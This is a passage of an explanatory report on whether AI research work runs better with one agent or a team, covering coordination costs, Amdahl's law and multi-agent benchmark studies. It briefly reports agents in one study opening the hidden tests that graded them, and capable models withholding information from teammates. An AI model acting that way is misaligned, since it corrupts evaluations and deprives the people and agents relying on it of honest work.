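Intel's Itanium processor is an example of a badly divided project. Ethiraj and Levinthal quote a Wall Street Journal account of its design, which involved as many as 500 people. Separate groups each designed one piece of the chip without knowing exactly how the pieces would fit together. In mid-1996 the team put the modules into one floor plan for the first time and found that the chip was too big to manufacture economically. The modules kept growing as the groups refined them, and Intel had to move to a new manufacturing process, which delayed the project by a few months. After that, engineers who sped up slow signals in one module kept upsetting the timing in others, and a single change could disrupt the work of several hundred people.

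An AI project can fail in the same way without any agent reporting a problem. Suppose the loss starts at 2.34. Working separately, one agent lowers it to 2.31 with a new data filter, and another lowers it to 2.32 with a new way of splitting text into tokens (with both losses converted to the same unit). If the changes were independent, combining them would give about 2.29, but the team merges them and gets 2.36. Both agents' reports are accurate, so a person who reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

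The team can detect this with four runs, repeated enough times to rule out chance: neither change, each change alone, and both. The interaction is the gap between 2.36 and the expected 2.29. If one agent then reworks its part and the gap disappears, the problem was in that part. If the gap keeps coming back, or each repair breaks the other agent's work, the work is probably divided in the wrong place, and the team should give both tasks to one agent or change what the agents pass to each other.

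It also helps to assemble a rough version of the whole project early. This would have shown Itanium's groups sooner that their chip was too big. It would not have caught everything, because the modules were still growing and the timing problems appeared only when engineers began to tune the finished layout.

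## Second step: counting what the division costs

Splitting a project adds coordination overhead, even when the project divides cleanly. This overhead comes, in roughly this order, from specifying the interfaces, passing the context, waiting, merging the results, checking them, and redoing whatever went wrong. Most of these steps are small, but a mistake in an early one can waste everything that comes after it.

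### The costs in the order they arise

Someone has to specify what each part will pass to the next, and a complete specification can still fail. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, gave teams of coding agents an invoice calculation with eight steps. Teams of two and of four succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten times, always because of when they rounded the figures. The agent that calculated the tax had instructions to pass it on unrounded, and the agent that formatted the invoices had instructions to round once at the end. Each had half of the rule, and although every team discussed rounding, none settled it. In the smaller teams, a single agent handled both steps.

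Sending the context as a message takes almost no time. Zettl and Gosmar (2026) timed it at 7.2 milliseconds per handoff in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*. But their pipeline of a planner, a coder and a reviewer took 3.24 times as long as one call to the same model and cost 3.22 times as much, because each agent had to read the material again and write its own output. Together, the agents read 4.9 times as many tokens. These were small programming tasks that one call finished in a few seconds, so a planner and a reviewer had little to add, and the ratios may well be lower on longer work.

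The larger problem with passing context is that information gets left out. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) explains why this happens even when the writer is careful. Some patterns can be recognised only by combining several agents' observations, and an agent that makes one of those observations has no reason to put it in its note. If each summary draws only on the previous one, the observation is lost for good. Agents may also pass on nothing at all. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a run in which 98 of 554 workers did this, and their silence looked the same as a report that they had found nothing. In research, an untested idea could then look like one that failed.

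Dividing the work also adds waiting time when every agent has to finish before the team can merge, because the others must wait for the slowest. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), teams of up to five agents worked on sets of twenty small programming jobs. The slowest agent in a round typically finished 2.64 seconds after the average one when the jobs had fixed owners, and 1.42 seconds after it when agents chose their own jobs, since a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one had not started.

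That freedom made merging harder. Agents that chose their own jobs sometimes edited the same file at once and overwrote each other, and their teams failed a median of 19 tests per run, compared with 4 for teams with fixed owners. A coordinator can prevent silent overwriting, but agents still have to repeat work. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes one agent fixing a login bug while another removed duplicated code from the same files. The second agent's change was rejected because it was based on an outdated version, so the agent had to redo it on top of the fix. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) suggests that test runs are also wasted on versions that can never be combined, but this is a hypothesis the paper does not measure.

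Checking takes time even when nothing is wrong, and a checker can introduce errors. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to work as a small organisation, in which a chief agent brings in up to eight specialist agents. In one project, a specialist misread a ring of four carbon atoms as a ring of three and wrongly corrected another agent, which then had to fix the mistake.

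The last source of delay is repeated work, which can happen even after a good handoff. In the tests in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), the receiving model sometimes repeated an operation that the note correctly recorded as finished. This wastes little time if the operation is reading a file, but a lot if it is a training run. Poor handoffs also force the next agent to rediscover information. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), coding agents that took over interrupted jobs with only the code needed a median of 93 to 122 steps, depending on where the first agent had stopped, though this includes the steps to finish the job. When the first agent stopped while repairing a failure, giving its successor the full log raised the share of solved jobs from 35% to 48%, but that is only four more jobs out of 31.

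An integrated agent avoids most of these costs, apart from checking its work and the occasional handoff to itself.

### One cycle through a pipeline

In a hypothetical research cycle, proposing a change takes 10 minutes, writing the code 20, running the experiment 60 and evaluating the result 10. One agent doing everything needs 100 minutes. A pipeline with a separate agent for each stage has four handoffs, including the one that returns the result to the proposing agent for the next cycle. If each handoff takes 5 minutes, the cycle takes 120 minutes.

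Now suppose that each handoff has a 5% chance of losing something vital, and that the team notices only at the end and has to repeat the cycle. All four handoffs succeed with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the team needs 1 / 0.81, or about 1.23, attempts on average. The expected time is then about 147 minutes. Of the 47 extra minutes, 20 come from the handoffs and 27 from repeating the cycle.

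The 5% is a guess, but it is close to the one available measurement. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimated from 1,012 logged runs of multi-agent systems that about one brief in sixteen goes off target. At that rate the expected time would be 154 minutes. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because a run that goes wrong tends to loop and record more handoffs. An agent that misunderstands its brief may also return something useful, and then the team would not have to repeat the whole cycle.

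If the experiment is instead a 24-hour training run, the work takes 1,480 minutes and the handoffs add only 20, or 1.4%. But if the team still finds faults only after the run, the expected total is about 1,842 minutes, 24% more than the work alone.

That figure depends heavily on when the team finds the faults. Suppose the team catches any loss in the first two handoffs before starting the run, and keeps all of the run's records, so that a loss in the last two means repeating only the evaluation. If the checks take no time, the expected total falls to about 1,507 minutes, less than 2% above the work alone. With long runs, it hardly matters whether a handoff takes five minutes or one, but a ten-minute trial on a tiny model before the real run could save hours.

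### Brooks's law and Amdahl's law

Only one agent works at a time in that pipeline, so dividing the work can only slow it down. Dividing work saves time when agents run in parallel, and two old rules describe how much.

Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, proposed it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues who would otherwise be working, and the team has to divide the work again. People also have to talk to each other, and a team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four people make 6 pairs and sixteen make 120.

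The first of these reasons is weaker for agents, which can read a project's notes in minutes. If every agent talks to every other, the number of links grows with the number of pairs, as it does for people. If they all go through one coordinator instead, it grows only in proportion to the team's size.

Amdahl's law, which already appeared as the reason a fixed delay matters more as research speeds up, gives the best speedup a team can reach. If *s* is the serial share, the fraction of the work that has to happen in sequence, then *k* agents finish

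speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times as fast as one. Suppose 30 minutes of a 100-minute job are serial. Four agents need 30 + 70/4, or 47.5 minutes, a speedup of 2.1. Even with unlimited agents the job takes 30 minutes, so the speedup can never exceed 3.3. (Some growth models of takeoff put a similar ceiling on the research effort of a whole industry.)

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law by arranging their twenty jobs so that about 90%, 50% or 20% of the work could run in parallel. Speedups rose with the parallel share, as the law predicts, but were mostly below its limit, even for the 90% jobs. Across all the arrangements, teams with fixed owners had a median speedup of 1.36. Teams that chose their own jobs had a median of 0.88, so they were typically slower than one agent.

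### Adding the cost of coordination

Amdahl's law ignores coordination. The simplest correction is to add a term *c*, the time the team spends coordinating as a fraction of the time one agent would need for the whole job:

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* + *c*)

The table gives the speedup for a serial share of 0.3 under three assumptions about *c*. The first assumes no coordination overhead. In the second, each pair of agents adds 0.01. In the third, all agents go through a coordinator and each adds 0.01.

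| Agents | No coordination cost | 0.01 per pair | 0.01 per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 1.87 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 2.58 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| 16 | 2.91 | 0.65 | 1.99 |

An overhead of 0.01 is one minute in a 100-minute job, which is negligible for two or four agents. But sixteen agents that all talk to each other spend 120 minutes on coordination, more than one agent needs for the entire job. In this example the best team has four agents, and a team of twelve or more is slower than a single agent. With a coordinator the best size is eight, and a team of sixteen is only slightly slower.

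### What the formula leaves out

The term *c* combines two kinds of overhead. When two agents exchange messages while the others keep working, the team loses a little of its capacity, but when everyone has to stop until a question is settled, the whole delay adds to the total time. Zarov and colleagues separate the two in their version of the formula. If the delays that stop everyone are as long as the parallel part of the job, 70 minutes in the example, no team of any size can finish sooner than one agent.

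Their version also includes the share of parallel work that turns out to be useful, since agents may duplicate or obstruct each other's work. Coordination raises that share, so the time spent on it isn't all lost. In their training runs, teams that hardly coordinated and teams that coordinated most both scored below average. Small teams did best when they spent 5–15% of their working time on coordination, and larger teams did best at 15–20%. The differences were small, and hard problems may themselves lead teams to coordinate more.

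The formula also assumes that the parallel work is divided equally, so it leaves out time spent waiting for a slow agent. It leaves out repeats too, which caused more than half of the delay in the pipeline example. It doesn't account for whether several agents do better work than one, or for how many tokens they use. On the mostly serial jobs, Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams with fixed owners used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

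Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, which may be its most important limitation when applied to research. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, under which extra workers do more work in the same time instead of the same work in less time. If a team spends 30% of its time on serial work and the rest on experiments that can run in parallel, sixteen agents can do 0.3 + 0.7 × 16, or 11.5, times as much work as one agent in the same period, ignoring coordination overhead. This speeds up research only if the extra experiments are worth running. Sixteen agents that test sixteen learning rates at once may save a laboratory several consecutive cycles, but they cannot shorten a 24-hour run, and they may have to queue for the same processors.

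### How overhead grows in practice

The numbers in the table depend on how *c* grows with team size, which researchers have started to measure. Destefanis and Aste recorded every message and file access in 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents. In one task, each agent had part of the description of a single program, and the team had to piece it together. Teams of two sent an average of 6.1 messages per run, teams of four sent 28.5 and teams of eight sent 71.3. In a second task, a chain of steps with different owners, doubling the team multiplied the messages by about 3.8. This is close to the fourfold increase expected for large teams if messages grew in proportion to the number of pairs.

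Most of this growth came from agents contacting each other once early in the run. After that, each kept in touch with only a few others. Growth also stopped in the largest teams. On a sixteen-step chain, teams of four, eight and sixteen sent 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages, because the largest teams switched from writing to individuals to writing to everyone at once. The 0.01-per-pair column is therefore probably too pessimistic for large teams on work of this kind. The shared-description task has no results above eight agents, and its growth up to eight came partly from overstaffing. The description had only four parts, and the four agents without one sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

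The results also varied a lot when the measurements were repeated. Destefanis and Aste collected data on many of the arrangements twice, with identical prompts and the same model. On the shared-description task, doubling the team multiplied the messages by about 3.4 in one collection and 5.4 in the other. One arrangement averaged 31.4 messages per run the first time and 2.0 the second. The chain task gave nearly the same results both times, probably because it left the agents fewer choices about how to organise themselves. A laboratory that times a team once on open-ended work therefore learns little about how long that team usually takes.

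When teams of eight had to coordinate through shared files, they wrote about 42% fewer tokens on the shared-description task, because one file could replace many messages. On the chain task the same rule added about 10%, since those teams already passed their work through files. In 234 runs, agents found and opened the hidden tests that graded them, so Destefanis and Aste repeated some of the eight-agent runs on the shared-description task with the tests out of reach. The file rule again replaced most of the messages, cutting them from 134 to 26 per run in one comparison. They did not repeat the runs with smaller or larger teams, so there is no such check on how messages grow with team size, though the main results held when they dropped the affected runs.

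Zarov and colleagues measured time instead of messages, over 12,852 runs on long software and betting tasks. Coordination took 12% of the agents' working time with one specialist, 27% with four and 30% with eight. This pattern matches a hierarchy, where the share levels off, much better than a team where everyone talks to everyone. But the specialists spent much of this time talking to one another and little with the chief agent. The average share per agent was 21%, but it drops to 12.5% if reading and writing the shared archive counts as ordinary work.

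With a serial share of 0.3, nine agents that never needed to coordinate would have a speedup of 2.65. If they spent 30% of their time coordinating but none of them had to stop and wait, the speedup would fall only to 2.43.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the team from 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications and counted tokens. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight agents and then rose. They call this size the empirical optimum, but the total rose with every increase in team size, so one agent used the fewest tokens. Beyond roughly eight agents, the total grew faster than the team. The token counts combine coordination with ordinary work, and the experiment did not record how long teams of different sizes took, so it can't show whether the larger ones were faster.

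In a separate test, Wu and colleagues compared a team under one coordinator with a single coding agent, Claude Code, on five applications. The team averaged 214.5 seconds and the single agent 159.7. Most of that gap came from one application, on which the team took twice as long. On the other four, the team was about 6% slower.

The largest reported reduction in overhead comes from Qian and colleagues, whose rules have agents announce their intended changes before they start. A coordinating program compares the announcements and warns the agents about overlaps. Three agents reviewed a code change that touched three connected modules, first one after another with a person relaying questions, and then in parallel under the new rules. Overhead fell from 68.65 seconds to 3.02 and total time from 131.76 seconds to 27.38, while the time spent on the review itself hardly changed.

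Qian and colleagues ran each arrangement once, and the comparison favors the new rules. The review work took 63 seconds in the first arrangement, so removing all the overhead would have accounted for 69 of the 104 seconds saved. The other 35 came from working in parallel, which agents can do without the new rules. Much of the overhead also came from the design of the first arrangement, in which each agent waited for the previous one and found conflicts only after the work was done. Three agents that worked in parallel and merged their reviews at the end would have been a fairer comparison, but the study did not include one.

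## Comparing one agent with several on the same task

Coordination overhead may be worthwhile if a team of agents succeeds where one agent would fail. Researchers test this by comparing the team's success rate with the single-agent baseline, the success rate of one agent working alone on the same task. Many published gains for teams come from comparisons in which the lone agent did far less work than the team.

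### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The single agent and the team should have the same model, tools and instructions, and the same total amount of computing. If only the team can search the web, the experiment mostly measures the value of web search. Computing is the hardest to equalise, because a team uses more of it by default. Five agents that debate a question for three rounds make fifteen calls to the model, while an agent that answers once makes one. Extra attempts help even if the agents never talk, because a majority vote cancels some of their random mistakes.

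Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. In one of them, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a plain vote on the five agents' first answers, before any debate, 74.7%. Answering five times helped, and the debate then undid part of the gain. Across the studies that reported both a single answer and a vote, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat a vote. Most of the 53 wins over a single answer were small enough to be chance.

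Six of the nine studies were designed to challenge claims about the benefits of teams, so the sample is not neutral. Many of the comparisons also involve debates in which every agent reads the same question, so discussion can't add information that the agents lack. A team can help more when its agents have different evidence, can check answers with an outside tool, or run on different models that make different mistakes.

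"The same amount of computing" is also ambiguous. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six quantities it could mean: reasoning tokens, all tokens, money, time, independent attempts and tool calls. Two systems rarely match on all six, so he proposes counting a team's win only if the lone agent used at least as much, and a team's loss if the lone agent used no more.

The result can depend on which quantity is held equal between the single agent and the team. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a lone agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching the total tokens read and written would mostly have penalised the team for having several agents read the same material. They counted only the tokens each system wrote, including its hidden reasoning, and had all the agents in a team share one allowance.

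When researchers match budgets, one agent usually performs about as well as a team. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five team designs equal reasoning tokens. The single agent matched or beat the teams unless its ability to use its context had deteriorated past a certain point. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team and a single agent both scored 73.9%, although the team used two to three times as much computing.

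### The Google and MIT study

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared teams of agents with single agents on multi-step tasks that require tools. They tested 260 configurations, each combining one model, one architecture and one benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but one was no longer available for two of the six benchmarks.

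The comparison covered a single agent and four team architectures. In an independent team, the agents work in parallel without contact, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. A centralised team works under an orchestrator. The agents in a decentralised team debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also talk to each other directly.

The table gives results from the longer preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). The changes are relative, so +81% on Finance-Agent means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

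| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (an analyst's questions) | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
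| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's account of the first version, already included the losses of 39 to 70% on PlanCraft. The logs suggest that the teams lost because they divided work that was simple for one agent. To craft a diorite wall, a lone agent looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. On Finance-Agent, by contrast, one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third studies a merger's effect on operations. A lone agent had to do these one after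 another and covered each of them thinly. The small losses on coding are consistent with Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), where two models working together did worse than one alone.

Kim and colleagues gave every architecture the same prompts and tools and, on average, the same 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But they report that a lone agent had about three times as many successes per token as a centralised team, although both solved about 46% of the tasks, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens in total. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, the results where teams did worse than a lone agent still hold, but those where they did better are less certain.

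The study's best-known numbers are its error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. Kim and colleagues credit the orchestrator with catching errors before they reach the final answer. The factors estimate, from the tokens in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Measured by failed tasks, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed 63% of their tasks and lone agents 53%.

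### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once one agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's strength, the number of tools and agents, the single-agent baseline and several measures of coordination. In the equation's standardised units, the effect of adding agents is 0.040 − 0.236 × the baseline. This reaches zero when the baseline is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. They describe the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an architecture, not a universal law.

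Across 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, the equation correctly predicted 15 times (94%) whether the best team would beat one agent. This check is weaker than it sounds because the equation had been fitted to all six benchmarks, including these two. Each success rate also came from only 20 tasks, so it could easily be off by 20 points.

Small samples can also make such a rule look right when it is wrong. Suppose one agent and a team would both solve 45% of the tasks in the long run. On 20 tasks, the lone agent may solve 11 by luck, while the team solves the expected 9. The agent then appears to be above the threshold, and the team appears to do harm. If the agent has bad luck and solves only 7, it falls below the threshold and the team appears to help. The rule predicts both outcomes correctly, though the two systems are equally good. Yang and Shi prove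 a general version of this point and also simulated a check of the rule on 16 pairings. Even when teams really did help weak agents more than strong ones, the rule got 15 or more right only 4% of the time, so luck probably contributed to the reported score.

The statistical evidence for the threshold is also fragile. The −0.236 is no longer statistically significant after a correction for all the data coming from only six benchmarks. The effect of the baseline on its own remains significant, and Kim and colleagues treat this as support for the threshold. But that effect mostly means that teams do better on tasks where a single agent also does better, which would be true with or without a threshold.

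With only six benchmarks, it is also hard to tell whether teams do worse because a task is easy for one agent or because it can't be divided. A single agent scores above 45% on PlanCraft, but the steps in PlanCraft also have to happen in order, and that alone could explain the teams' losses. Workbench is above the threshold as well, yet decentralised teams gained slightly on it. Kim and colleagues gave nearly the same complexity score to Finance-Agent (0.41), where teams had their best results, and PlanCraft (0.42), where teams had their worst. They conclude that what matters is whether the task can be divided.

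Yang and Shi tested the threshold on a new kind of task, customer service conversations in which an agent looks up and changes records. Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In two of these comparisons, the single agent succeeded only about a third of the time. By the threshold, the team should have helped there, but it scored 13 and 22 points lower. These results don't cleanly refute the threshold, because the team's orchestrator never saw the list of database tools, and only about a quarter of its instructions to change a record were carried out exactly as written.

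The rule is most useful as a warning against adding agents when one already does well. If a single agent succeeds 80% of the time, a team can raise that rate by at most 20 points and can lower it in many ways. A low baseline doesn't show that a team will help, because the task may be hard for reasons that adding agents doesn't address.

### What an R-squared of 0.373 permits

Kim and colleagues report that their equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373. They divided the configurations into five groups and predicted each group's success rates with the equation fitted to the other four. An R² of 0.373 means that the squared errors were 37% smaller than if they had guessed the average success rate every time. The typical error was only about 21% smaller, since the square root of 1 − 0.373 is about 0.79.

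Most of that accuracy has little to do with coordination. An equation that uses only the model's strength, the number of tools and the number of agents already reaches an R² of 0.360. Adding all the measures of coordination and their interactions raises it by 0.013, while the results for the five groups varied with a standard deviation of 0.17. In the first version, which had four benchmarks, the R² was 0.513.

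The equation is better at ranking architectures than at predicting success rates. It picked the best of the five for 87% of the configurations left out of the fit, compared with 20% for random guessing. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the ones used in the fit. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the equation predicted success rates on it poorly. It is therefore useful for choosing between architectures for tasks like these, but not for calculating how well a team would do on a research project.

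The nine models are also out of date. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, and later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra have overtaken them. Stronger models raise the baseline on any fixed task, but people also give them harder tasks, which lowers it again.

### Accuracy and cost on ten benchmarks

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding, reading and following instructions. Every system ran on GPT-4.1 and answered the same 3,302 questions in each of three runs. The single agent averaged 76.65%. One team, EvoAgent, averaged 79.70%, and the other five averaged between 1.7 and 8.8 points below the single agent.

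Fu and colleagues limited the steps in each agent run, but a team could make several runs, so the designs used very different numbers of tokens. Two of the losing teams relied on debate and used 1.39 and 4.34 times as many tokens as the lone agent, so a shortage of tokens can't explain their losses. The other three losing teams used between a third and half as many tokens as the lone agent, and they might have done better with more.

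EvoAgent, which searches for better instructions for its agents, used 27% more tokens overall than the lone agent, so its win would normally be inconclusive. However, it beat the lone agent with fewer tokens on three of the ten benchmarks, and one of these, a set of reasoning puzzles, accounted for about 65 of its roughly 100 extra correct answers per run. This is a real advantage over this particular agent, but it may come from the search for better instructions. Fu and colleagues did not test a lone agent with instructions improved in the same way.

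The ranking also changed with the task and the model. On GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and reading files, EvoAgent scored slightly below the lone agent, but another team, Jarvis, beat the lone agent 46.7% to 37.6% and used fewer tokens. With the open model Qwen3-32B in place of GPT-4.1, the lone agent beat every team on GAIA. These were single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

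### Small agents against one larger model

A team can also save computing by using a smaller model. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a team whose agents all ran on a model with 8 billion parameters. An orchestrator planned the work and called on a web searcher, a coder and a file reader. They compared the team with two lone agents that could use the tools directly, one on the same model and one on a model four times as large. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the orchestrator or lone agent could reason before acting.

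| Benchmark | One small agent | Small team | One large agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web and file research) | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| MuSiQue (linking several facts) | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Average time per question | 24.8 s | 8.5 s | 34.3 s |

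In the conference abstract, the researchers write that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger single models, but the table shows the team ahead only on AIME, tied on GAIA and slightly behind on the other three benchmarks.

Cooperation can't explain the win on AIME either, because the orchestrator made no tool calls on those problems and so never used the other agents. The system's stored notes, which held its plan and earlier results, apparently helped more than cooperation did. When Żywot and colleagues removed them, the system's AIME score fell from 55.0 to 36.7, below that of the small lone agent.

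The notes also help explain the speed. A lone agent rereads its whole history at every step, including the raw output of every search, whereas the orchestrator reads a short record of what it has done. In this system, dividing the work avoided the kind of rereading that slowed Zettl and Gosmar's pipeline. A lone agent that kept a similar summary might be just as fast, but Żywot and colleagues did not test one.

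### Signs of failure in the logs

A success rate doesn't show why a team failed. Researchers who have read the logs found several recurring signs.

- Agents repeat work, like the PlanCraft agents that looked up what their teammates could already see. An agent may also repeat its own failed action. In one of Żywot and colleagues' runs, an orchestrator that could not reason before acting called a video tool fifteen times, though the tool did not exist.
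- An instruction refers to things that don't exist, which suggests that its writer lacks context. Of the orders to change a record in Yang and Shi's experiment, 13% named a tool that did not exist, and another 19% used the wrong names for its inputs.
- An agent reads something important and never mentions it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents different parts of the evidence, and in only 6% of cases did every agent mention everything that it had been given beyond the shared facts. The experiments in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that several capable models withheld information from teammates even though sharing it cost them nothing.
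- A correct result turns into a wrong one on its way to the final answer. Fu and colleagues followed 371 mathematics problems through one team of debating agents. The team changed 36 correct first answers to wrong ones and corrected only 6.
- The agents agree without any new evidence. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, five debating agents were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions. Five agents that answered separately were unanimously wrong on only 2.4%.

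Some of these failures also occur without a team, so the lone agent's logs are worth reading too. Kim and colleagues found that the rate at which agents left out information they had already established was 16 to 25% for lone agents, depending on the benchmark, and 8% for centralised teams. An orchestrator that combines the results can notice omissions.

### From short tasks to weeks of research

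The tasks in these experiments are short. In Kim and colleagues' study, a lone agent took about seven turns per task, and a centralised team took about 28. Żywot and colleagues' questions took seconds to answer. The comparison could shift in either direction over a research project of several weeks, which can involve thousands of steps.

Longer tasks may favour teams because a single agent's context eventually fills up. Tran and Kiela found that teams could compete when a single agent made poor use of its context. Short benchmarks rarely cause that problem.

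Handoff errors could also do much more damage in longer tasks. At the 5% risk per handoff assumed in the pipeline example, forty handoffs would all succeed only about 13% of the time if nobody checked the work along the way. Most benchmark questions also have a known answer, whereas researchers often have to judge whether a result is correct, and a wrong one can send a project in the wrong direction for days.

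The contrast between Finance-Agent and PlanCraft probably carries over best to a project lasting weeks, because it depends on whether the steps need each other's results, not on how long they take. The exact percentages, especially the 45% threshold, are much less likely to hold.

Comparing systems at equal token budgets is the right way to test whether teamwork itself helps, but a laboratory may care more about how soon it gets the result. Kim and colleagues and Fu and colleagues compared success and token use but not completion time. A laboratory in a hurry might choose a team that uses three times as many tokens as one agent but finishes in half the time, even though that team would not win a comparison at equal token budgets.

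## Comparing the two structures on real research tasks

Since early 2026, several groups have let agents work for hours, days or weeks on a real research task, in most cases making a small language model train better or faster. The agents choose the experiments as well as run them, so these trials are closer to a laboratory's work than the short benchmarks are.

### Karpathy's loop and his research group

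In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released *autoresearch*, a program that makes one agent repeat the research cycle without supervision (Karpathy, 2026). The agent may edit only one file, which contains the whole training program of a small model. It changes the file, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improves, and starts again. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. A person writes only the instructions, in a separate text file.

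Two features of the design prevent misleading results. The score is the loss per byte of text instead of per token, so differences in vocabulary size don't distort comparisons between architectures. The five-minute time limit also puts larger networks at a disadvantage, because they complete fewer training steps.

Karpathy left an agent running this way for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). In a later round, the time to train a model to GPT-2's level fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that he had told the agent to take ideas from a public competition in fast training, and that it produced new architecture code as well as new settings. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that some of the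 adjustments it found affect one another, and that Karpathy had missed them in months of tuning by hand. An agent that runs every experiment itself can more easily notice such interactions because it has all the results.

Karpathy had tried a group of agents a few weeks earlier. In *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, Rhodes describes eight agents, four running on Claude and four on Codex, each with its own GPU for training. Their task was to remove the component of a small model that limits how extreme its raw scores can become, without making the model worse. Karpathy tried them as independent researchers and as a team of juniors under a chief scientist. Each research programme had its own branch of the code, and the agents communicated through simple files.

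The group of agents did not work, and Karpathy blamed their ideas, which he called "just pretty bad out of the box". The agents ran variations that made little sense and compared them with weak baselines. One reported that a larger network gets a lower loss, which is nearly always true if the larger network also trains for longer. However, the agents carried out clearly described ideas well.

These complaints have little to do with how Karpathy divided the work. The same models would probably have proposed the same poor experiments alone, and a five-minute limit like the one in his later loop would have exposed the mistake about network size. Claude and Jozo (2026) write in *AI Organizations Are Emerging* that the version with a chief scientist gave more coherent results, but they quote no such comparison from Karpathy and give no scores or timings. Karpathy still expects research to move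 to groups of agents. He told his followers in March that the loop should come to resemble a community of researchers, with many agents tuning small models and passing the most promising ideas up to larger models.

### One agent, parallel subagents and a relay

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares three structures using Karpathy's training program on one consumer graphics card. In the first, a single agent follows the original loop, with one change and one training run per round.

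In the second structure, three subagents each propose a change without consulting the others. The card trains the three versions one after another. If more than one beats the current best, a coordinator combines the successful changes into one program and trains that too. The combined version replaces the best individual one only if it scores better.

The third is a relay of specialists. An architecture expert edits the program and passes it, with a short explanation, to an expert on the optimiser and learning-rate schedule, who edits it and passes it to an expert on efficiency and memory. The program goes round twice, so the experts edit it six times before the system first trains it. If the run crashes, an engineer agent repairs the program and the system trains it again.

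All three systems kept a written record of what had worked and failed, and checked programs for obvious errors before training them. Shen and colleagues tested each system with training runs of 300 and 600 seconds.

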